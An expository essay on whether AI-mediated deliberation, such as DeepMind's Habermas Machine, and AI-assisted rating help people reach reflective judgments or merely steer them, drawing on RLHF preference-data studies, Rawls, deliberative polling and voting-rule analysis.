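# AI-mediated deliberation and AI-assisted rating as inexpensive routes to reflective judgment

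## Quick verdicts, reflective judgments and how to tell reflection from influence

AI-mediated deliberation uses language models to help a group of people discuss a question and reach a position they can share. A model may draft a statement for the group, summarize its members' opinions, or add prompts and questions to the discussion. AI-assisted rating uses language models to help one person judge something, usually the output of another AI system, by supplying evidence, arguments or questions before the person decides. Both aim to help people reach judgments they have thought through, with much less time and money than this normally takes.

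A quick verdict is a judgment that a person gives in seconds or minutes, without discussion, added information or time to reconsider. A reflective judgment is one that a person holds after weighing the relevant reasons and objections, and still endorses on reconsideration. Developers mostly use quick verdicts to shape language models because they cost little to collect. An AI assistant that supplies reasons might help people reach reflective judgments, but it might also just move them toward the assistant's own leanings. Such a shift is steering, even if nobody intended it, and it can be impossible for an observer to distinguish from reflection.

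### From a rater's click to a model's behavior

The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, raters, whom a developer pays to compare or judge outputs, rank several responses by a criterion such as harmlessness. Second, if more than one rater judged the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses the rankings, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate or rank any text. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce more of what the reward model scores highly. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the language model directly on the same kind of preference data, without a reward model.

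Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores the reward model gives to two responses, and training adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln(60/40)$, about 0.41. A split of 80 to 20 gives 1.39. In practice, the pipeline can collect just one verdict per pair and use similar pairs to estimate the split. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that this shortcut treats raters, wordings and occasions as interchangeable.

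The formula has no term for how a rater arrived at a choice, so a choice made after an hour's thought counts the same as one made just to get to the next item.

### What a quick verdict measures

People will answer questions they have no view on. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many survey respondents, when asked the same policy question again, gave answers with little relation to their earlier ones. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Some surveys have even asked about laws that do not exist. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate a non-existent policy, and that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to do so. Respondents seem to guess what the imaginary law is about and judge their guess, rather than answer at random. This is a bigger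 problem than random answering, because random answers tend to cancel out in a large sample and shared guesses do not.

Even when people have relevant values, they often form a preference only when asked, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. People choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate", although the information is the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for both problems in two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person sometimes rated identical or near-identical items. One rater scored a "Hello" and its stock reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a reworded version of the same request. When prompts were equivalent in meaning,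 scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of comparisons.

Rating a greeting involves little moral judgment, and the 16.7% figure rests on only three pairs of prompts. The harm ratings are more troubling. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that inconsistency leans toward permissiveness. The scale could explain some of the difference, because a rater who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room for the 15-point differences that count as inconsistent. Either way, the majority verdict depends on which raters the developer keeps, and the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which majority is better.

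Wu tested how firmly raters hold a verdict moments after giving it. Fifty people on an online work platform compared pairs of AI responses and justified each choice on the next page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Raters objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's association with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which simply called Lucifer a planet, the same rater praised it as specific and accurate.

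The experiment casts doubt on the idea that raters have a settled ranking and would notice at once if someone reversed it. The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data, because nobody swaps answers like this in a real pipeline. Participants who said nothing about a swap may also still have partly noticed it, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation and some of the justifications still described the original choice.

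Unstable verdicts are a bigger problem because the damage is hard for developers to see. Wu reversed known fractions of the labels in an existing dataset and trained reward models on the altered copies. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that is easy to overlook. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses was a better gauge, falling by half at 16% reversed labels in a small model and at 33% in a larger one. Reversals confined to the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while the same number among clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Contested moral and political questions are mostly close calls, so unstable verdicts do the most harm on these questions.

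Language models are not an obvious replacement for human raters, because under explicit social pressure the median model in Wu's tests switched from its earlier choice 91% of the time.

### Moral answers over two weeks

Answers that change within seconds might just reflect carelessness. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed people for up to two weeks, repeatedly asking them which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, with up to three days between sessions.

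The researchers repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session, shuffling the order of the features and switching the patients between left and right so that participants would not recognize the repeats. In the two easy comparisons, one feature favored one patient and seven favored the other. In the two medium ones, two features favored each patient and four were tied. In the two hard ones, four features favored each patient.

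Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions; 132 completed all five. For each repeated scenario, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their own more common answer. On average, people did so between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often on the harder scenarios.

Someone who tossed a coin at each of six to ten presentations would depart from their own majority answer only 34 to 38% of the time, so the 20% at the top of the range is more than halfway to chance. People who took more features into account were also less consistent, and people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. A few extra seconds evidently did not make answers more stable, though this does not show that thinking makes judgment worse, since hard cases take longer.

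Keswani and colleagues trained AI models to predict participants' choices, and the models were less accurate for people whose choices were less stable. They sorted participants by how consistent their repeated answers were and by how well statistical models of their choices in different sessions agreed with each other. When each person had a separate neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points when a single language model was trained on everyone's choices.

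The right response depends on why people changed their answers. Roughly half the participants belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may have been working out what they cared about case by case, in which case the later answers are better. Choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues want future studies to collect people's reasons as well. Their participants were laypeople judging invented patients, and two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. Those who stayed were probably more diligent, so the true instability could well be higher.

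### Considered judgments and deliberative polls

Rawls (1951) faced a version of this problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted to test ethical principles against people's moral judgments, so he had to decide which judgments were good enough to use. For Rawls, a "considered" judgment comes from someone who has nothing to fear or gain from the outcome and who feels certain of the judgment. It concerns an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and follows a careful inquiry into the facts and a fair opportunity for everyone concerned to state their side. It is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way. It also does not come from consciously applying an ethical principle, because then it could not test that principle.

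The kidney answers fail this standard in several ways, and most preference data would do no better. The cases were hypothetical, some were deliberately difficult, respondents didn't hear any patient's side, and many of the answers were unstable.

Rawls later shortened the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarizes the version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly, meaning that the person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has no personal stake. The person then adjusts considered judgments and principles to fit each other until they agree. In the "wide" form, the person also weighs the relevant arguments for and against a broad range of principles, ideally all of them, though Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish the process.

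The definition of reflective judgment at the start of this section follows Rawls in requiring that a person weigh reasons and objections and still endorse the judgment on reconsideration, but it drops his condition that they feel certain of it. Critics of that condition argue that a lack of confidence is no reason to discard a judgment in advance. For example, someone with far-right commitments may feel only weakly inclined toward equality, yet reflection might vindicate that inclination. AI assistants add another reason to be cautious about felt certainty, since fluent text can make a person more confident without giving them any new grounds for confidence.

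In *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt go further and would drop Rawls's entry conditions altogether, because they think the process of adjustment should itself expose distorted judgments. That seems reasonable for a philosopher who has years, but a rater with ten minutes and a single assistant is much less likely to discover a distortion, so the circumstances of the judgment still matter.

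The best-known attempt to get considered judgments from ordinary citizens is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin originated in 1988. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the procedure. Organizers poll a random, representative sample and invite its members to spend a weekend together. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put the questions they develop there to competing experts and political leaders. Then they answer the original poll again. At a 2011 event in South Korea, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, while support for South Korean nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%.

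Random variation like that in the kidney study could not have produced the first of those shifts, because random answers move a group toward an even split and this group moved far past it. But we can't tell from a before-and-after difference alone whether the arguments changed people's answers or whether the moderators, the other participants or a slant in the briefing did. The lab holds that the results represent what the public would conclude if it had the chance to become informed and engaged, but that inference depends on how balanced the materials were.

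Fishkin explains the scarcity of reflective judgments as the result of a trilemma. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, democracies want everyone's voice to count equally, as many people as possible to take part, and participants to think carefully, but these aims conflict. A mass vote is equal and inclusive, but voters have little incentive to study an issue because one ballot among millions will not change the result. An online forum can combine discussion with wide participation, but it lets organized interests dominate. A deliberative poll secures equality through random selection and gives people time to think, but it typically includes only a few hundred people at once.

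Deliberation can also be slow. Tessler and colleagues cite the reform of the American kidney allocation rules, which took 20 years and repeated rounds of consultation with patients, doctors and the public. Practitioners and patient groups praised the outcome. The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues examine as a way around the trilemma, drafts a statement for a divided group in seconds. Speed matters even more in model training, because a developer who wants verdicts on tens of thousands of items cannot hold a weekend conference about each.

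### What the rater is there to do

How bad it is for an assistant to influence a rater's judgment depends on the rater's role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Under *extension*, raters stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. OpenAI's researchers took this view in their 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. They said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them. Under *evidence*, raters tell the designers something the designers did not know, either a fact (is this dosage correct?) or a community's views (would people here find this offensive?). Under *authority*, the raters' decision counts because of who they are. They act as a small legislature, representative of the public, and their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even when the developer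 disagrees.

Each role needs different raters and different quality checks. For extension, the developer should pick raters who think like the designers, and can score them against the designers' own answers. Raters who supply factual evidence need expertise. For community opinion and authority, the raters should be a representative sample. Coyne warns against treating agreement among these raters as a sign of quality, since a diverse public has no reason to agree.

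If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment, an AI assistant that pulls them toward the designers' view helps in the same way as a good instruction manual. It does harm only if it misrepresents that view, which the designers can check by answering a sample of items themselves.

For factual evidence, the danger is that all the raters make the same mistake. If 101 raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority will be right about 98% of the time, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. If they all defer to an assistant that is right 80% of the time, each rater becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%, however many people the developer hires.

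When the goal is to find out a community's views, an AI assistant changes what is being measured. A developer who set out to learn what people find offensive instead learns what they find offensive after hearing from a particular model. That is fine if it is what the developer wants to know, but it doesn't measure the community's existing views.

When raters are consulted for their authority, their standing comes from representing the public. If the assistant largely settles the outcome, its maker has exercised a power that nobody granted, while the public appears to have made the decision. This does damage regardless of accuracy. Coyne describes a related abuse as "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises deference to raters while keeping much of the control.

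In many pipelines, the raters' role is unstated, and features suited to one role can then undermine another. Coyne gives the example of a developer who wants community standards but removes the raters who disagree with the designers. Giving every member of a representative sample the same opinionated assistant would similarly defeat the purpose of recruiting that sample.

### Why agreement cannot settle it

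Suppose a developer randomly divides 300 raters into three groups of 100 and asks them all whether a younger or an older patient should get a kidney. The first group works without an assistant. The second has an assistant that emphasizes the years of life a transplant would add, and the third has one that emphasizes how long each patient has waited. The results in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

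| Group | Favor the younger patient | Chance that two raters agree | Best-fitting reward gap for the younger patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60 of 100 | 52% | +0.41 |
| Life-years assistant | 80 of 100 | 68% | +1.39 |
| Waiting-list assistant | 25 of 100 | 62% | −1.10 |

Agreement rises within both assisted groups, but the groups reach opposite conclusions despite being comparable. Rising agreement therefore does not by itself show that people have reflected. A reward model trained on either assisted group's judgments would be more decisive than one trained on the unaided group's, but the two assisted groups' reward models would push a language model in opposite directions.

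Because people were assigned to groups at random, the assistants caused the 55-point difference between the assisted groups, apart from sampling error. This doesn't show that the assistants merely swayed both groups. The life-years assistant may have pointed out something relevant that most people overlook, and a fuller discussion might end near 80. There is also no special reason to trust the unaided figure of 60, since it is a tally of quick verdicts. The percentages are consistent with all of these possibilities.

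Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the general point that asking for a preference is already an intervention in it. A system that satisfies the preferences people express may be respecting those people, or it may have shaped them into wanting what it provides. One of their remedies is a constraint they call reflective endorsement:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \leq \varepsilon$$

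Here $\tau$ is the whole history of a person's interaction with the system, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end of it, and $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how much the person, looking back, would prefer that things had gone differently. The system must keep this regret below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. But $\theta_T$ is a product of that history, so someone whom the system has thoroughly steered will look back with satisfaction. So although endorsement is necessary, evidence of reflection must also come from outside the person's present state of mind.

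### Five checks

Five questions supply that evidence, and they apply to any system that claims to help people judge.

1. Do differently inclined assistants lead to the same verdict? The kidney example fails here, and needs no answer key to fail. On questions where reasonable people differ, the thing to look for is a similar split of opinion under each assistant, since unanimity would be suspicious. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because two models with similar training may share a lean.

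2. Does the verdict last? This is the part of Rawls's stability condition that concerns one person over time. A verdict that fades within days was probably a passing effect of the conversation. Any follow-up needs a comparison group, though, since Keswani and colleagues saw up to a fifth of answers change with no assistant involved. Persistence alone proves little, given that steering can last too.

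3. Does it survive the best opposing case? Rawls required a fair hearing for all sides, and wide reflective equilibrium requires attention to the arguments against a principle as well as those for it. The fair version of this test presents the two cases in both orders to different people. If whichever side speaks last tends to win, neither verdict was reflective.

4. Does help remain help when the AI is wrong? Averages can hide the answer. Imagine raters who are right 70% of the time alone, and an assistant that is right on 80% of items. With its help the raters score 95% where it is right and 30% where it is wrong, for an overall 82%. The total has gone up by 12 points while performance on the assistant's errors has dropped by 40. Accepting a wrong answer in this way is over-reliance, and detecting it takes an answer key, a set of independently established correct answers. Purely moral questions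 have none, but experimenters can plant errors in the factual claims on which a moral verdict rests.

5. Do people given equal time without AI reach the same place? Deliberative polls show that opinions can move a long way with no AI in the room, so a comparison between people who spent twenty minutes with an assistant and people who answered at once measures the twenty minutes along with the assistant. If an unaided control group with the same time arrives at the same verdict, the assistant has at most saved effort. If it arrives somewhere else, the assistant has contributed either information or a push, and giving another group the same facts on paper would help to show which.

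## The Habermas Machine: how it drafts a statement for a divided group

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind developed to help small groups find common ground on political questions. It takes each member's written opinion and generates a short group statement meant to express what they can all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), with experiments on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

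The experiments date from 2023 and used Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model much weaker than current ones. A current model would probably write better statements, so the experiments remain useful mainly for their procedure and comparisons.

### The 2022 predecessor

Most of the Habermas Machine's parts come from an earlier DeepMind project. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them in groups of four or five, and paid them about £15 an hour. Each member wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. The language model Chinchilla then drafted 16 candidate statements, and a reward model estimated from each member's written opinion how much that member would agree with each draft.

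An ordinary reward model gives a text one score for everybody. This one gives a separate score for each person, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores. Bakker and colleagues used a standard family of formulas from welfare economics:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + u_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$ in a group of $n$, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight goes to the least satisfied. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula is the utilitarian rule, a plain average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks drafts by the product of their scores. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. Bakker and colleagues call this rule Rawlsian, because Rawls argued for judging social arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

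Suppose five people's predicted scores for one draft are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 2, and for another 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The utilitarian rule picks the first draft, with an average of 5.2 against 4.8. The worst-off-first rule picks the second, because its lowest score is 4 instead of 2.

The choice of rule made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected by the average, the product or the lowest of the predicted scores, and no rule reliably did best even on the measure it was meant to maximize. In the only comparison distinguishable from chance, the least satisfied member's rating was higher for statements selected by the average than for those selected by the lowest score, the opposite of the intended effect. Bakker and colleagues suspect that maximizing the average had already raised the ratings of the strongest dissenters, leaving little for the other rules to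 improve. Noise may also have contributed, because the lowest score depends on a single uncertain prediction, while an average smooths out the errors in all five.

Groups preferred the system's statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time. When participants compared their favorite machine statement with their favorite opinion from another member, they preferred the machine statement 65% of the time, though this comparison favors the machine because members hadn't written their opinions to please the group. About half the questions split the group at the outset, and on 41% of those the system produced at least one statement that everyone agreed with at least somewhat.

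Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the machine was using people's opinions or just writing statements that anyone would like. For some statements, they silently left out the opinions of one or two members. The excluded members agreed with these statements about half a point less on a seven-point scale than the included members did, but the two groups rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements were therefore at least partly tailored to the people whose opinions were included.

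### One round, step by step

The Habermas Machine keeps the drafting model and the personalized reward model, but replaces the welfare formula with an election. A session lasts about an hour and covers three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, a group of about five people goes through the following steps.

1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
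2. The drafting model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. The personalized reward model takes one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system runs an election with the predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several finalists.
5. The members rate the finalists for agreement and quality and rank them. A second election, this time with real ballots, picks the group's initial statement.
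6. Each member writes a private critique of that statement.
7. The machine drafts again, now with the opinions, the initial statement and the critiques to work from, and the members rate and rank the revised versions.
8. Each member chooses between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

Mediators call this a caucus procedure, in which the mediator hears each party separately and then proposes something they might all accept. Members do not talk to each other or read each other's opinions. This spares them social pressure, but means they encounter other people's reasons only through the machine's text.

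The simulated election gives every member one equal ballot, but the reward model fills it in by predicting the member's preferences. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English. Those people's ballots would only loosely reflect what they want. The election can also choose only among the drafts on the ballot, and the system had no mechanism for making those drafts diverse beyond preventing exact duplicates.

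The reward model learned from quick judgments. Tessler and colleagues converted participants' rankings of earlier statements into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them, as developers do in RLHF. In the 2022 experiments, participants had about a minute to rate each statement. They rated each one twice, and Bakker and colleagues discarded the ratings of almost a third of them because the two sets didn't match well enough. So although the Habermas Machine is meant to support deliberation, it learned what people find acceptable from much the same kind of data used to train chatbots.

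### The simulated election

The 2026 follow-up explains why the team moved from scores to rankings. Adding up scores assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. A ranking shows only the order of someone's preferences, so people gain nothing by exaggerating.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Take five people and three statements, A, B and C:

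| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | C | A |

If only first choices counted, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. A runoff that eliminated B would pass its one vote to C, which would then win 3 to 2. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) proves that a candidate that beats every rival head to head is always the sole winner under the Schulze method, so B wins. Although only one person ranks B first, nobody ranks it last, which is roughly what one would want from a statement of common ground.

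Sometimes no candidate statement beats all the others. Suppose nine people prefer P to Q by 6 to 3, Q to R by 7 to 2, and R to P by 5 to 4. Each statement then loses to one of the others. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. The chain from P through Q to R has a strength of 6, while R's direct win over P has a strength of 5, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, because its direct win has a strength of 6 and the chain from Q through R to P has a strength of 5. P therefore wins, and the closest of the three contests, R's win over P, is in effect overridden.

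Tessler and colleagues chose this method because it keeps near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. This matters because one model writes all 16 drafts, so many of them are bound to be similar.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think this voting rule is unsuitable because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. In the five-person example, if the fifth member changes sides and ranks the statements A, B, C, then A beats both rivals 3 to 2 and wins, although two of the five rank it last. B loses, even though it is still nobody's last choice.

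Chooi and colleagues propose a safeguard called the proportional veto core. It lets a coalition block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the statements to it. Larger coalitions need a smaller share. Two people out of five make up 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. In the changed example, the two dissenters both prefer B and C to A. That is 67% of the statements, so they can block A. The other three can block C in the same way. Nobody can block B, so it is the only statement left.

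They also point out that ignoring duplicates can do harm. If the machine writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, it wins under the Schulze method, which treats the 99 as a single candidate. Under the veto rule, even a small minority could block the insulting statement, because nearly all the drafts are neutral.

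Tessler and colleagues found that minority opinions influenced the winning statements on average across many groups, but this doesn't guarantee that the minority in a particular group split three to two will influence its statement. In simulations with preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, Chooi and colleagues found that the Schulze method could pick statements that did badly by the veto standard. How often this happens with real groups is unclear.

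### Against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators. They recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received some training in writing group statements. They also earned a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. These bonuses could add about half to their base pay. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine. Neither the mediator nor the machine could revise its statement in response to critiques.

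Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements also got higher ratings for agreement and quality. The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, even though the researchers had used several pilot studies to find ways to get the mediators to write more. Length affected how people ranked and rated the statements, but the machine still led in agreement ratings after a statistical adjustment for length.

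Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, scored the statements on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing, which are arguably the qualities that matter most in a mediator. The higher "perceived fairness" mentioned in the article's opening summary presumably refers to the result about the writer's own opinion. After a strict correction for testing nine qualities, only the result for clarity and informativeness would remain significant.

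The machine beat amateurs by a modest margin, and its clearest advantage with outside readers was in the writing. A professional mediator, who would talk to the parties and ask them questions, might be much harder to beat. But even rough parity with a paid, motivated amateur is useful for keeping costs down, because the machine can serve any number of groups at once.

### What the critiques and the election contribute

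In three further rounds of data collection, 1,692 participants chose between their group's initial statement and the version revised after their critiques. They preferred the revised version 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

Tessler and colleagues ran a control to test whether the critiques had improved the statements. Participants might have favored the revised version because they had just spent several minutes criticizing the draft and wanted to believe it got better, or because they saw the revision last. In the control, 245 new participants in 50 groups wrote critiques, then judged some statements generated with the critiques and some generated without them. They ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, even after an adjustment for length.

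That control is a good test of whether the machine uses what people tell it. It can't show whether writing a critique changed the critic. Finding fault with a statement is probably the most reflective part of the hour, but everyone in this experiment did it, so there is no comparison group.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. According to the 2026 follow-up by Tessler and colleagues, the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed. In the 2022 results, by contrast, training the drafting model on highly rated statements raised agreement about three times as much as selecting among its drafts did, although the two effects were closer on unfamiliar topics. The later reward model learned from rankings and had more data, which might explain the difference.

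In the 2024 paper, the specially trained Chinchilla system also outperformed a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model. Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the reward model on human preferences for this task. I would not assume from a comparison that old that the Chinchilla system would still beat a prompted model from late 2026.

### What endorsement measures

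The system is designed to write statements that participants endorse, and endorsement is also the main measure of its success. Participants answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?" on a seven-point scale. A statement can score well in several ways without anyone having thought further about the issue.

People may prefer a statement partly because it is well written. Bakker and colleagues say they do not know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which also received more top marks for quality. People may have had trouble rating agreement and quality separately. The later reward model was also trained on quality ratings as a secondary target, so it may have learned to favor well-written statements as well as ones people agree with.

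A statement that everyone endorses can also be vague. A group split on the voting age could unanimously endorse the claim that young people's voices matter and that any reform needs care. According to the 2026 follow-up, optimizing for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". In groups of five, the evidence is against vagueness as the main reason members endorsed the machine's statements, since outside raters found them more informative than the mediators' statements and excluded members agreed with them less.

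Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may keep their own view but endorse a statement because it reports the range of views fairly and accurately, as a kind of settled disagreement. A legislature or a company might learn a lot from such a statement, but people can agree that it describes the group correctly without making a judgment about the voting age.

An example that Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the divisive questions shows how hard it is to interpret endorsement. Three people had written about speed limits. One was happy with the higher limits but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles an hour in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits in general, to reduce pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and liked the reductions near schools. The machine's statement was that the current limits were appropriate,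 and that there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speeding affects fuel use and pollution.

Two of the three members had asked for some reduction, but the statement recommends none and doesn't mention road deaths. A member who wanted lower limits might still endorse it because the others had persuaded them, because it seemed a tolerable compromise, or because it read well and mentioned pollution, and the rating would be the same in each case.

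To make a reflective judgment, a person must weigh the relevant objections, but in this procedure each person sees only the objections that the machine includes. The third member, who was content with the limits, would not have learned from this statement that someone in the group wanted to lower them to save lives.

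## The Habermas Machine: why participants' opinions moved, and whether that was deliberation

Tessler and colleagues measured opinion change separately, because endorsement ratings can't show whether the Habermas Machine changed anyone's mind. For each question, participants rated how far they agreed with a short position, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first of a session's three discussions and again after the last. Their ratings changed and, on average, moved closer together, but the cause is disputed.

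### How far opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measure agreement with a group agreement index, which is the gap between the share of a group's members on one side of a question and the share on the other. A group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points, an evenly divided group scores 0, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main cohorts, which had 1,692 participants in total, the index rose by an average of 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points.

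In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points. One such move in every five groups, or one person in 25, would produce an average rise of 8 points.

The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, and by similar amounts in the other two. This is mostly the same effect as the first cohort's 8.6-point shift, although the number is larger. If every newly unanimous group had started with a single dissenter who then switched sides, those groups alone would account for about 6 of the 8.6 points. A group counts as unanimous when everyone is on the same side, so a member who somewhat agrees counts the same as one who strongly agrees.

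A comparison group is essential because the index can rise in closely divided groups even when people change their answers aimlessly. Suppose a group splits three to two and one member, picked at random, changes sides. If that member comes from the minority, the split becomes four to one and the score rises from 20 to 60. If the member comes from the majority, the split becomes two to three and the score stays at 20. In unanimous groups, aimless changes lower the index. The kidney study found that people do change their answers aimlessly.

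Participants also reported that their view had moved closer to the group's after 30.1% of discussions, moved some other way after 4.6%, and not changed after 60.3%. Yet when they had to pick the best expression of their current view, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion 66.6% of the time. These figures must overlap, so in at least 27% of cases someone reported no change of view and still preferred the machine's text to their own. For those people, the text's appeal probably came more from better wording than from new reasons.

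The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings followed the positions the rest of their group had started from. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground lets people shift their views. The causation could also run the other way, because someone the group has already won over has more reason to endorse its statement.

### When people only read one another's opinions

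Tessler and colleagues tested whether learning what others in their group think, as people do from the group statement, could be enough to make them agree more. They recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's written opinions instead of group statements. The agreement index in these groups did not rise (−0.5 points, standard error 1 point), and the difference from the main cohorts was statistically significant.

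This result makes random answering an unlikely explanation for the rise in the main cohorts. It also shows that people do not reliably converge when they answer the same question twice and see other people's opinions in between.

It doesn't isolate the machine's contribution, though. The comparison groups saw no common text, but they also wrote no critiques, so they did less work on each question. The article's summary describes them as people who "directly exchanged views", which overstates what they did. They read paragraphs and could not reply to them, and no group in the study held a conversation.

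The contest with human mediators provides a little evidence here, because it also left out the critiques. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds the human mediator won, Tessler and colleagues found convergence similar to that in the main cohorts. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, likewise reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the convergence may come from the caucus procedure itself, whoever does the drafting.

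That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Members of those groups saw both a human statement and a machine statement in every round, so either could have changed their opinions. The rounds that the human won may also have been on questions where agreement came easily. If the conclusion holds, the machine has no special power to change minds, and its advantage is that it does the work of a briefly trained amateur faster and at lower cost. Whoever drafts the common text would also have some influence over the group's final opinions.

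### Majorities gained more often than minorities

About 77% of the discussions in the main cohorts began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. The pull toward the majority was stronger than it looks from these figures, because minorities would grow more often if people changed sides at random. In a group split four to one, for example, four people could leave the majority and only one could join it.

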